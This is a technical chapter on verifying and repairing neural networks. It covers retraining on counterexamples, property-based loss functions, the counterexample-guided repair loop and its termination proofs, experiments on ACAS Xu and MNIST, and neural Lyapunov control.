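| Counterexamples, random but at least a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, evenly spread | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples, concentrated where earlier ones appeared | 78.4% | 78.7% |

The first row overstates the improvement because the test set contains only pictures that the original network got wrong. Another network trained on the same data from a different random start would probably get some of them right. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the counterexamples still did clearly better on precision.

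The concentrated samples in the last row improved precision about as much as the others but hardly improved recall. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that adding adversarial examples to the training data may bias the network towards the parts of the input space they came from. The risk is greater with solver output. For the maintenance network, nearly all the added points would have high humidity, and the new network could learn to treat humid conditions differently.

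Adding more counterexamples did not always help. In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues varied the number they added as a share of the original training set. Precision on a fresh set of counterexamples was 70 per cent before retraining. It rose to 76 per cent with 8 per cent added and to 82 per cent with 17 per cent added, or about 255 pictures. Adding 35 per cent made almost no further difference, and at 50 per cent precision was slightly lower. Accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 98 to 99 per cent.

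They then repeated the cycle, each time searching for counterexamples to the best network so far. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard the growing difficulty of finding counterexamples as an informal measure of increasing assurance. This assurance covers only pictures that this generator can draw and this sampler can find.

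The later rounds also made most networks worse on the first round's counterexamples, which the average accuracy does not show. Of the eight networks produced in the second and third rounds, four in each, seven had lower precision and recall on those counterexamples than the best network of the round before, even though the first round's additions were still in the training set. In the second round, for example, adding 17 per cent lowered precision on the old counterexamples from 82 to 74 per cent. A team that repeats the cycle should therefore keep a test set from every round.

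The kind of failure can also change from round to round. *Teaching by Failure* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned addition from its own mistakes. At first it failed on carrying a single digit. After training on those sums, it failed on several carries in a row, and by the fourth round most failures were answers of the wrong length. Patterns found in one set of counterexamples may therefore no longer apply after retraining.

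### Adding new samples from the failing conditions

A team can use the counterexamples to find out which conditions lead to failures, then add new samples from those conditions to the training data instead of the counterexamples themselves. These samples include inputs that the network already handles correctly, so the network is less likely to learn a special rule for a few unusual points.

Dreossi and colleagues tried this with an error table, which lists the properties of every misclassified picture. They restricted the generator to the car models, backgrounds and settings that the table suggested. In 10,000 attempts it produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. Adding 250 pictures generated this way to the training set gave 76.6 per cent precision and 88.1 per cent recall on the mixed test set, almost the same as adding 750 random counterexamples.

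However, the principal component analysis they used to choose which settings to vary is doubtful. They first explain that a small value in the main component marks a sensitive feature, but later treat the features with large values as the sensitive ones, so it is unclear how much the choice of brightness and position contributed. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes the toolkit later used on TaxiNet, also lists two simpler ways to use an error table: selecting pictures from it at random, or selecting the most similar ones.

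How broadly to define the failing condition is the hardest decision. *Scenic* (2018), the paper that introduced the scene-description language, starts from one picture in which squeezeDet had mistaken a single car for three. The experiment varied some parts of the scene and kept the rest fixed. Precision was 80.3 per cent when the model and colour of the car varied but only 50.5 per cent when the background did, so the background was not the main problem. Further variations pointed to the car's closeness to the camera and the angle of view. The next step was to replace 400 of the 4,000 training pictures, a tenth of the set, in three different ways:

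| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Any car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Any close car seen at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on the copies made the network worse, presumably because it overfitted to one scene. The broad condition helped most, although the shallow angle matched the original failure more closely. Recall fell by about a percentage point with the broad condition. The table doesn't show how much the results varied over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

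In a separate experiment with cars that partly hide one another, replacing 5 per cent of the 5,000 training pictures raised precision on such cars from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent and left the results on ordinary pictures unchanged. These figures are averages over eight runs. The training set stayed the same size in both experiments, so the improvement came from the content of the new pictures.

These replacements were small. A larger amount of new data can do harm even when the diagnosis is correct, as TaxiNet's extra pictures of the runway intersection did. It is sensible to try several amounts, starting with 5 or 10 per cent, and to test each resulting model on ordinary inputs as well as on the failing condition.

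### Equal class sizes are not enough

If one class fails much more often than another, rebalancing the training data may not remove the difference. FANNet attributed the greater fragility of AML leukemia samples to the training set, which had 27 ALL samples and only 11 AML. Naseer and colleagues later tested this explanation by deleting ALL samples at random until both classes were the same size, training new networks and applying noise again. AML samples were still more likely to fail.

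Unequal numbers of samples therefore can't be the whole explanation. Naseer and colleagues propose that a dataset is balanced when each class has about the same density, meaning the number of samples per unit of volume in the region the class occupies. If AML patients differ from one another more than ALL patients do, 11 samples of each would still cover the AML region more thinly.

Their method, UnbiasedNets, tries to even out the coverage by adding synthetic samples and removing redundant ones:

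1. Add increasing noise to the test samples to find how much the network tolerates, and count the misclassified samples in each class.
2. For each class, find the lowest and highest value of every feature in the training data, and widen this range by the noise tolerance.
3. Where the ranges of two classes overlap, cut out the overlap.
4. Group the data with k-means clustering, which assigns each sample to the nearest of k centres, and use the clusters to narrow the ranges further and exclude outliers.
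5. Draw random samples within the final ranges, with more for the class that failed more often.
6. Cluster each class again and keep one sample from each cluster, which removes near-duplicates.
7. Check that the features correlate with one another about as they do in the real data. If they don't, generate new samples.

Each synthetic sample gets the label of the class whose ranges it came from, and no expert checks it. The noise tolerance is supposed to keep the label correct, but it comes from the biased network. A box of separate feature ranges can also include combinations of values that no patient has, and the correlation check in step 7 catches this only on average. Step 3 makes wrong labels less likely by avoiding values that both classes share, but as a result the method adds no samples where the classes meet, which may be where they would help the network most.

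Naseer and colleagues measured unevenness by dividing the number of misclassified samples in each class by the number classified correctly. The bias is the largest difference between one class's ratio and the average ratio of the others. For example, if noise makes the network misclassify 2 of 20 ALL samples and 4 of 14 AML samples, the ratios are 0.11 and 0.40 and the bias is 0.29. A bias of 0 means that the network misclassifies every class at the same rate.

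They compared UnbiasedNets with four standard ways to equalise class sizes. Undersampling deletes samples from the larger class, and oversampling copies samples from the smaller one. SMOTE creates new samples between existing ones, and ADASYN is an adaptive version of SMOTE. The second dataset, Iris, contains measurements of flowers from three species, with the same number of each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs:

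| Training data | Bias, leukemia | Bias, Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Undersampling | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.11 |
| Oversampling | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE | 0.15 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN | 0.24 ± 0.06 | not applicable |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |

On the leukemia data, UnbiasedNets reduced the bias by about 45 per cent. Its advantage over SMOTE is smaller than the variation between runs, and the test set has only 34 samples. On Iris, the average bias was slightly higher than with the original data. Oversampling and SMOTE did much worse, but the comparison was unfair to them. They need unequal classes, so Naseer and colleagues first selected half of the Iris samples at random, which left less real data to learn from. The original Iris network is more informative because it had a bias of 0.47 even though its classes were exactly equal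 in size.

The method has two further weaknesses. On the leukemia data, adding synthetic samples alone and deleting redundant samples alone each reduced the bias slightly more than the full method did. Naseer and colleagues still recommend the combination, because deletion leaves less data to learn from and synthetic samples may merely resemble existing ones. On MNIST, the method did not work at all. The network had 98.8 per cent test accuracy but a bias of 0.84, even though the classes were nearly equal in size. Each pixel's range was so wide that images drawn at random from these ranges did not look like digits.

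For a small table of measurements, it therefore seems reasonable to try undersampling or SMOTE first, then measure the bias under noise again. If balancing the class sizes doesn't change the bias, the next thing to check is how widely each class varies. Where part of a class's range has few samples, adding real ones is safer than adding synthetic ones.

### Putting the property into the training loss

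Property-driven training needs no label for the counterexample. It translates the property into a penalty, which is high when the network breaks the property badly, and adds this to the ordinary loss. In the version that Flinkow and colleagues use, training minimises the average over all training examples of

λ × (prediction error at x) + (1 − λ) × (highest penalty over all x′ in the input set)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. For each example, a gradient search looks for the x′ with the highest penalty, and training then changes the weights to reduce both terms. After the change, the search starts again.

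This differs from adding counterexamples to the dataset in two ways. Each violating point is used for one step and then replaced by one found for the new weights, so old counterexamples don't accumulate. The penalty also enforces only what the property requires. At the corner of the maintenance box, it would push the score up to 0 and no further. The label at the base input still matters, because the prediction error keeps the network useful. Without that term, a maintenance network that never calls for an inspection would incur no penalty. Adversarial training also searches for the worst input at every step, but it trains the network to predict the original label there, so it covers only one kind of property.

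Flinkow and colleagues tested two groups of penalties on MNIST. The property required that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. With ordinary training, the property held under attack for only 0.5 per cent of the test images. With a penalty called DL2, this rose to 92.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from 99.3 to 97.0 per cent. A penalty based on fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, gave about the same protection but reduced accuracy to 86.3 per cent.

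They also trained a controller for a small gliding drone, which steers by moving its centre of mass. One property required the drone to pitch down whenever it was far above its intended path. The share of test cases that withstood an attack rose from 34 to 98 per cent, but the controller's average error rose by about 80 per cent. For a property that limits how abruptly the output can change, the share rose from 0 to 94 per cent, but the error became six times as large, reaching 18 per cent of the controller's output range. All the drone percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were only 64 test cases.

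These results come from attacks alone. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that training with a penalty gives almost no formal guarantees.

### When the attack fails but the verifier succeeds

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, repeated the test with a verifier. They trained networks with several penalties, attacked them and then ran Marabou on a random part of the test set, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Their own penalty is called QLL. These are averages over five training runs:

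| Property | Penalty | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never confuse clothing with footwear | None | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Keep the right digit (MNIST, ε = 0.2) | None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
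| | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Report one of each pair of opposite faces of a die | None | 83.8% | 25.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The most striking result is in the Gödel row, where the attack failed on almost 95 per cent of the images but the verifier found a counterexample for more than 99 per cent. For the die, the network trained with DL2 looked far safer than the ordinary network when tested with the attack, but verification showed that it was no safer.

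One likely reason is that DL2 and the fuzzy penalties stop changing once the property holds. For the maintenance network, the DL2 penalty is max(0, −f). Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), where f is 0.15. The penalty is 0 there and at all nearby points, so the gradient is zero and the search misses the violation at the corner (0.7, 0.7, 0.8). QLL uses −f itself, which keeps rising as the readings rise, so the search reaches that corner. With a flat penalty, training finds few violations to correct, and an attack that tests the network using the same penalty finds few to report. Even QLL would miss the corner if the search started at the base input, where the ReLU is inactive.

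QLL also treats combined conditions differently. If a property requires two conditions with penalties a and b, the Gödel logic considers only the worse one. QLL combines them as

(1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

which approaches the larger of the two as p grows. With p = 5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, about 73 per cent of the correction goes to the second condition and 27 per cent to the first. Training therefore concentrates on the worse violation without losing sight of the other.

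The experiments don't separate these two effects, as Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also vary widely between training runs, and the 46.0 per cent for MNIST has a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points. They describe the experiments as demonstrations that don't reflect real applications. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) also considers it unclear which of these logics suits training best. Ideally, the penalty would be sound, which *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) defines as meaning that a low loss guarantees the property. Flinkow and colleagues have no proven loss threshold that gives this guarantee for QLL, so a team still needs the verifier to find out whether training worked.

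### Training on the verifier's bounds

Certified training raises the verifier's lower bound on the margin until it is above 0, instead of searching for violating points. For the maintenance network, the bound over the whole box is −0.18, so training would detect the violation without depending on where a gradient search starts.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends certified training over training on counterexamples alone for networks that control physical systems. Counterexample training usually needs a carefully chosen starting network, and the result may be hard to verify even if it is safe. In certified training, a loose bound can keep the penalty above 0 for a network that already meets the property, so the method splits any box where training makes no progress and trains on the smaller boxes. In one test with a simulated quadrotor, verifying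 the certified network took a fifth of the time needed for one trained on counterexamples. Training can also combine the two methods by adding a term for counterexamples to the loss.

The main limitation is the range of properties that a method can express. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls translating a property into a penalty the weakest form of property-based training, but notes that methods with stronger guarantees can usually express fewer properties. A team with an unusual requirement may therefore have to train with a penalty first, then repair the weights directly if the verifier still finds counterexamples.

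## Repairing the weights until no counterexample remains

Retraining on new data or with a penalty makes violations rarer, but the team learns only afterwards whether any remain. Repair makes the verifier part of the process. It changes a trained network until it meets a property it used to break, while preserving as much of its performance as possible. Boetius and colleagues analyse the most common form, counterexample-guided repair, in which the verifier supplies the counterexamples and determines when the repair stops.

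### The repair loop

Let θ stand for all the network's weights and J(θ) for a cost to keep low, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. The repair problem is to

minimise J(θ) subject to m(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

where m is the margin and X is the input set. This is a robust optimisation problem, which means that the constraint has to hold even for the worst x. X contains infinitely many inputs, each with its own constraint, so a solver can't simply list them all. The loop starts with none of these constraints and adds them one at a time:

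1. Run the verifier on the current network. If the answer is UNSAT, stop.
2. If the answer is SAT, add the counterexample to a list.
3. Find the weights with the lowest cost for which the margin is at least 0 at every input on the list.
4. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 needs only the margin, not a label for the counterexample. Every counterexample stays on the list as a constraint, so a later round cannot undo an earlier correction. Later rounds often did undo earlier corrections when Dreossi and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data.

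Boetius and colleagues also prove that if the loop stops, its result is an optimal repair. Step 3 solves the full problem with only some of its constraints, so if the solution meets all of them, no better solution can. The proof assumes that step 3 finds a true minimum, which gradient training doesn't guarantee. In practice, the final UNSAT answer still shows that the network meets the property, but a better repair may exist.

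Suppose an engineer has confirmed that the maintenance network shouldn't call for inspections inside the box, and wants to correct it by changing only the weight w on the ReLU term:

f = 0.3 − w × ReLU(v + t − 1) − 0.1h

The weight starts at 1, and the cost is its distance from 1. If the verifier exits early in the first round and returns the worst point in the second, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Counterexample | Constraint | New w | Lowest f in the box |
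|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.65, 0.65, 0.5) | 0.25 − 0.3w ≥ 0 | 0.833 | −0.113 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.7, 0.8) | 0.22 − 0.4w ≥ 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

The early-exit counterexample violates the property only slightly, so correcting it leaves the corner of the box in violation. Correcting the most-violating counterexample removes all violations, so an optimal verifier, which returns that counterexample first, would have needed only one round. At w = 0.55, the lowest score is exactly 0, so a rounding error in the deployed software could still trigger an inspection. Requiring a margin of 0.001 instead of 0 would give w = 0.5475 and avoid this.

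### When the loop is certain to end

The guarantee is worth little if the loop never stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that it always ends for some simple models and show that it can run forever in other cases:

| Model | Input set | Counterexamples | Certain to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Bounded, with flat sides | Most-violating | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neurons | Box | Most-violating | Yes |
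| Neural networks | Bounded | Most-violating | Unknown |
| Neural networks | Unbounded | Most-violating | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Any | Early-exit | No |

The proof for linear models uses the fact that a linear function over a box is always lowest at a corner. A box with three inputs has eight corners. Once a corner is on the list, step 3 keeps its margin at 0 or above, so it can't be a counterexample again. The loop therefore ends after at most eight counterexamples. This limit is finite for any box, but it can be huge, since a box with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

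The same argument works for any continuous function that only rises or only falls in each input while the others stay fixed. This includes single ReLU neurons, as well as the maintenance network when only w changes.

The proof of non-termination for unbounded inputs uses a network with one weight θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and the repair loop minimises the first output. The best repair is θ = −1. But the first output is 0 for any positive θ, so the loop starts there, and the verifier returns some x at least as large as θ. Correcting this while keeping the first output at 0 means raising θ to at least x + 1, which only leads to a larger counterexample. The weight therefore grows forever, moving away from −1.

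With early-exit counterexamples, the repair loop may never finish, even for a linear model. Suppose θ must be at least x for every x from 0 to 1, and each repair minimises the size of θ. The smallest θ that works is 1. But if the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2, θ takes each of these values in turn and never gets past 1/2. Each counterexample is valid, but the corrections they require shrink towards zero.

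### The open case

The unknown row in the table covers most practical repairs, including those for robustness properties and the usual safety properties of aircraft networks. Neither argument applies to these cases. The worst input for a ReLU network can lie anywhere in the box and can move when the weights change, so it is no longer enough to check the finite list of corners. The proof of non-termination needs counterexamples that grow without bound, which is impossible in a bounded set.

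The question still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop produces a safe result if it ends, but is not guaranteed to end in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 analysis for the claim that repair by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination.

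Kresse and colleagues prove termination for a different kind of model. Their controllers divide the states of a system into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Their method, ReachECO, calculates which states the system can reach. If one of them is unsafe, it looks for a different action there, and if no action helps, it goes back one step and tries again. For example, a car already going too fast to brake in time needs a correction earlier. Because there are finitely many cells and actions, the search must end, though the result may be "unknown".

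*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k weights can repair a network so that the property holds. If the new weights must come from a finite grid of values, the problem is at most one level above verification in the standard ranking of difficulty. If they can be any real numbers, the only known upper limit is a higher class that involves polynomial equations. Wurm points out that many tools search over real numbers and then round, so they solve the real-valued problem but return an answer to the grid problem. The verifier should therefore check the rounded weights.

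Restricting the weights to a grid would also guarantee termination, because each counterexample permanently rules out the current weights and only finitely many others remain. For any sizeable network, though, there are too many for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

A small required margin better explains why the loop tends to end in practice. Suppose step 3 requires a margin of at least 0.001 at each counterexample. In the maintenance network, correcting any counterexample then lowers w by more than 0.0025, because the ReLU outputs at most 0.4 in the box. So w falls from 1 to 0.55 in at most 180 rounds, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

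The argument extends to any ReLU network if the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits. An endless run would produce two counterexamples extremely close together. The network that violates the property at the newer counterexample would still satisfy it by a margin of at least 0.001 at the older one, but the output of a network with bounded weights can't change that much over so short a distance. This doesn't settle the open case, which allows a required margin of 0 and weights of any size. Step 3 may also find no suitable weights, and the limit on the number of rounds may be enormous.

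### Experiments on ACAS Xu and MNIST

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the theoretical weakness of early-exit counterexamples matters in practice. They modified the ERAN verifier to run as either an early-exit or an optimal verifier, and repaired the same networks both ways.

For step 3 they used SpecRepair, a tool that trains under constraints. It minimises

J(θ) + μ × (sum of the violations at the listed counterexamples)

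and if violations remain after training, it raises μ and trains again. Unlike the penalties in ordinary property-driven training, this one applies to a fixed list of points that the verifier has found. SpecRepair also asks for a margin of at least 0.0001, so the argument above may explain some of its success.

The ACAS Xu networks were the harder test. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, takes five measurements of an encounter with an intruder aircraft, and scores five advisories. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest, and therefore worst, score when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and very slow and the aircraft itself is fast. A violation would more likely cause a needless turn than a collision. Of the 45 networks, 34 violated this property.

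The original training data was not available, so Boetius and colleagues drew random inputs and trained the repaired network to reproduce the original scores on them. The MNIST test used a small convolutional network with 97 per cent accuracy. Each of its 50 repairs had to make the network robust around 25 training images, with ε = 0.03. Every repair had a limit of three hours:

| | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | Falsifier first, then early-exit verifier |
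|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks repaired | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Median agreement with the original network | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST repairs completed | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Median MNIST test accuracy | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, as the theory suggests, but each round took so much longer that the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most cases. The optimal verifier's six failures on ACAS Xu were all timeouts. No failed repair showed signs of an endless loop, such as an unusually high number of rounds.

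A falsifier can save more time. On MNIST, a gradient search found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, and they were often worse. Starting repair with this search was the fastest method in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the early-exit verifier alone. On ACAS Xu, the same search found almost no counterexamples, so Boetius and colleagues used another falsifier, SpecAttack. A team can start with whichever falsifier works on its network and switch to the verifier when the falsifier finds no more counterexamples.

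The accuracy figures are encouraging but should be read with care. The ACAS Xu comparison covers over 24 million inputs per network and leaves out those where the original network broke the property. The median also hides a strange result, in which a network repaired with SpecAttack agreed with the original on only 14.5 per cent of inputs, although its scores differed by no more than usual. This could be a misprint, or several advisories may have nearly equal scores, so that tiny changes alter which one is lowest. On MNIST, each repair covered only 25 images, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications of this size have no practical relevance.

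Repair can also fail because step 3 can't remove the counterexamples. For a network with just 20 hidden units that predicts particle collisions, only about 90 per cent of the repairs succeeded. Step 3 sometimes failed with the counterexamples from one search method but succeeded with those from another, so it is worth trying a different search method before concluding that a network can't be repaired.

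An experiment with 100 linear models shows how many possible repairs a loop can miss. Each model predicts a number's position in a sorted list, and the property limits its error to 100 positions. Only the corners matter for a linear model, so Boetius and colleagues gave a solver all the corner constraints at once instead of using a loop. This method finds a repair whenever one exists, apart from a small required margin, and 72 per cent of the models met the property afterwards. The loop with SpecRepair, limited to two rounds, repaired 58 per cent.

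### Side effects outside the box

A successful repair doesn't guarantee correct outputs for inputs outside the property's input set. At (0.8, 0.6, 0.5), the original maintenance network has f = −0.15 and calls for an inspection. After the repair, f is 0.03 and it doesn't. The vibration of 0.8 puts this machine outside the box, so the property doesn't cover it and the verifier didn't check it. If the machine does need an inspection, the repair that removed the false alarm has also caused a missed fault.

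Adding a constraint that this input must still trigger an inspection would leave no valid value of w, because the constraint requires w to be above 0.625 and the limit is 0.55. Changing the constant or the weight on humidity wouldn't help. The network's output depends on vibration and temperature only through their sum, so it is the same for (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) as for (0.7, 0.7, 0.5), which lies in the box and must not trigger an inspection.

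Changing the weights inside the ReLU separates the two. With ReLU(1.4v + t − 1.46) and w back at 1, the lowest score in the box is 0 and the score at (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) is −0.01. But (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), which also used to trigger an inspection, now scores 0.07. No choice of weights can keep both inspections, because (0.7, 0.7, 0.5) lies halfway between the two inputs and a single ReLU can't give a low score on both sides of it and an acceptable one in the middle. A full repair would need another unit. Some conflicts between a property and existing behaviour come from the network's design, so more rounds of the loop won't resolve them.

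Larger networks usually have more freedom, but side effects are still hard to avoid. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that earlier studies had reduced the number of newly broken cases but had not reported a repair that caused none. Constraints can protect a sample of important inputs during repair, but the team still has to test the repaired network on others.

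### Proven edits for points and regions

Some methods avoid the loop by calculating the edit directly. For a fixed input, the output of a ReLU network is linear in the weights of its last layer, so a requirement such as 0.22 − 0.4w ≥ 0 is a linear inequality. A standard solver can find the smallest change to the weights that satisfies a list of these inequalities.

Changing an earlier layer is harder because it can switch ReLUs on or off. PRDNN solves this by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy stays fixed and determines which ReLUs are active, while the other computes the values and can change. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that this new architecture turns the repair into a linear program. A later tool, APRNN, also uses linear programming but keeps the network's original architecture.

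The same idea can cover a whole region where the active units stay the same. The network is linear there, so imposing the property at the region's corners is enough. In the maintenance box, the region with an active ReLU is a prism with six corners. Imposing f ≥ 0 at all six gives w ≤ 0.55 without any counterexamples.

The difficulty is the number of regions. Teuber and colleagues listed tens of thousands of regions with violations for one small aircraft network. According to Boetius and colleagues, PRDNN's approach guarantees termination and the best possible repair, but is limited to two-dimensional inputs. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) adds that provable methods of this kind work only for networks made of linear pieces, and only for requirements stated directly on the output. "The robot must not collide" is not such a requirement,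 because a collision also depends on the robot and its surroundings.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses a solver to prove claims about edited networks over whole input regions, such as that an edit has removed a certain skill. The proofs treat the weights as exact fractions, but rounding can make the running program differ by about 10⁻¹³. The method is defined only for networks with one hidden layer, and most networks in use are much larger.

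A guarantee for a list of points does not cover a whole region, though the two are easy to confuse. In the first round of the maintenance repair, for example, the edit was correct at (0.65, 0.65, 0.5) but not at the corner of the box. Edits proven correct only at points are therefore suitable for step 3 of the loop, with a verifier to check the rest of the input set.

### Repair judged by tests

Methods that don't prove the repair correct can handle more kinds of networks and faults. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents BIRDNN, a tool that first samples the region where violations occur. It then either assigns each violating sample the output of the nearest correct one and retrains the network, or finds the neurons that behave most differently on correct and violating samples and searches for better weights for those neurons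 alone.

BIRDNN's guarantee is a probability. If a share q of the samples was correct before repair, the repair breaks a share v of those and corrects a share u of the rest, the result is

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

With q = 0.9, v = 0.01 and u = 0.99, this gives 99 per cent. That is the share of inputs on which the repaired network satisfies the properties, so one input in a hundred would still be a counterexample. Liang and colleagues wrongly call it the probability that the network satisfies the properties.

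Sun and colleagues choose which neurons to change with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. Here the contributors are neurons and the result is a wrong output. Exact Shapley values take far too long to compute for a large network, so their tool, SHARPEN, uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass. For a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a classifier give an attacker's chosen answer, it works in three steps:

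1. Run the faulty network and a clean one on the same input with the trigger, and measure how much each layer contributes to the output in both. The layers with the largest differences are the suspects.
2. Compare individual neurons within those layers in the same way.
3. Adjust only the suspicious neurons. A search method called CMA-ES tries random changes, keeps the better ones and learns which weights should change together.

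The search uses no gradients, so it also works with activation functions that many other methods can't handle. Sun and colleagues scored each tool on a combination of the repair's success and the accuracy it preserves. They report that their method's score beat those of the best competing tools by up to 10.56 per cent in removing backdoors, 5.78 per cent in resisting adversarial attacks and 11.82 per cent in reducing unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2 per cent.

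In SHARPEN, a repair is successful when the failure rate on test data falls below one threshold and accuracy stays above another. This is a different problem from the loop's, which requires that no violations remain. Needing a clean network in the backdoor example is also a practical obstacle, because a team that already had one for the same task could often just use it.

Language models can now edit weights directly. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in 18 small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the clinical protocol, but no data and no way to run code. Claude identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled requests also repaired every network, but changed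 nearly every parameter.

A repair that changes few parameters can still change much of a network's behaviour. The repair of the maintenance network changed a single weight but affected every machine with a high sum of vibration and temperature. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore tested each edited network on about 420,000 requests and counted the decisions that had become wrong. A repair passed if at most 5 per cent of the decisions in the flawed region were still wrong. The model also cleared too few healthy networks, only 2 of 5 without being pressed for an answer. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the method can't yet certify a network as correct. Their main networks have only 433 parameters and 32 ReLUs, so a verifier could probably prove them correct once somebody had written the protocol as a set of properties.

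The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Tried on or suited to | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with SpecRepair | Proof for the whole input set, if the loop ends | Networks with 300 to about 900 ReLUs | 99.6% median agreement on ACAS Xu, no visible loss on MNIST |
| PRDNN | Proof for chosen points, or for regions with two inputs | Networks made of linear pieces | Smallest possible edit |
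| ReachECO | Proof of safety over time, if the repair succeeds | Controllers with finitely many cells, in three tasks | No change outside the edited cells |
| SHARPEN | Thresholds on test data | Backdoors, attacks and unfairness | Accuracy typically falls by less than 2% |
| Edits by a language model | At most 5% error in the flawed region, in tests | 433 to 4,801 parameters | Median of three parameters changed |

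The last column mixes different measures, so readers can't use it to rank the methods. For a safety requirement on a small network, the loop is the best starting point because it gives a proof for the whole input set and has kept accuracy high in experiments. For a network that no verifier can handle, a method evaluated by testing may be the only option, and the team should then describe the result as fewer observed failures.

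### Training a controller together with its certificate

The loop has a second use in control engineering. A controller that steers a robot or balances a pendulum should be stable, meaning that the system returns to its target state after a disturbance. Engineers can prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every time step, so the system has to approach the target.

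Neural Lyapunov control trains one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function V. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the approach. A counterexample is a state where V does not decrease. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the common scheme, which adds these states to the training set and updates both networks until the search finds no more.

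A counterexample in this setting may come from a bad certificate rather than a bad controller. Suppose a controlled system moves from state (a, b) to (2b, 0) in one step. It reaches the target (0, 0) within two steps from anywhere, so it is stable. But with the certificate V = |a| + |b|, the state (0, 1) is a counterexample, because V rises from 1 to 2. With V = |a| + 3|b|, V falls from 3 to 2 there, and it also falls from every other state except the target, so only the certificate had to change. Training the controller and certificate together lets the loop correct whichever is easier.

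Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give a full version of the procedure:

1. Train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller.
2. Train V to fit this controller.
3. Train both networks together, using a gradient search every ten rounds to find states where V doesn't fall.
4. Divide the state space into cells and run a solver on each one. If any cell fails, add the counterexamples to a permanent list and return to step 3.

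The architectures used for V make it positive away from the target by construction, so the solver only has to check that V falls. The solver replaces the system's physics with simpler upper and lower bounds, so its counterexamples can be spurious and need to be checked against the real equations. The procedure repeats until verification succeeds, so it is not guaranteed to end.

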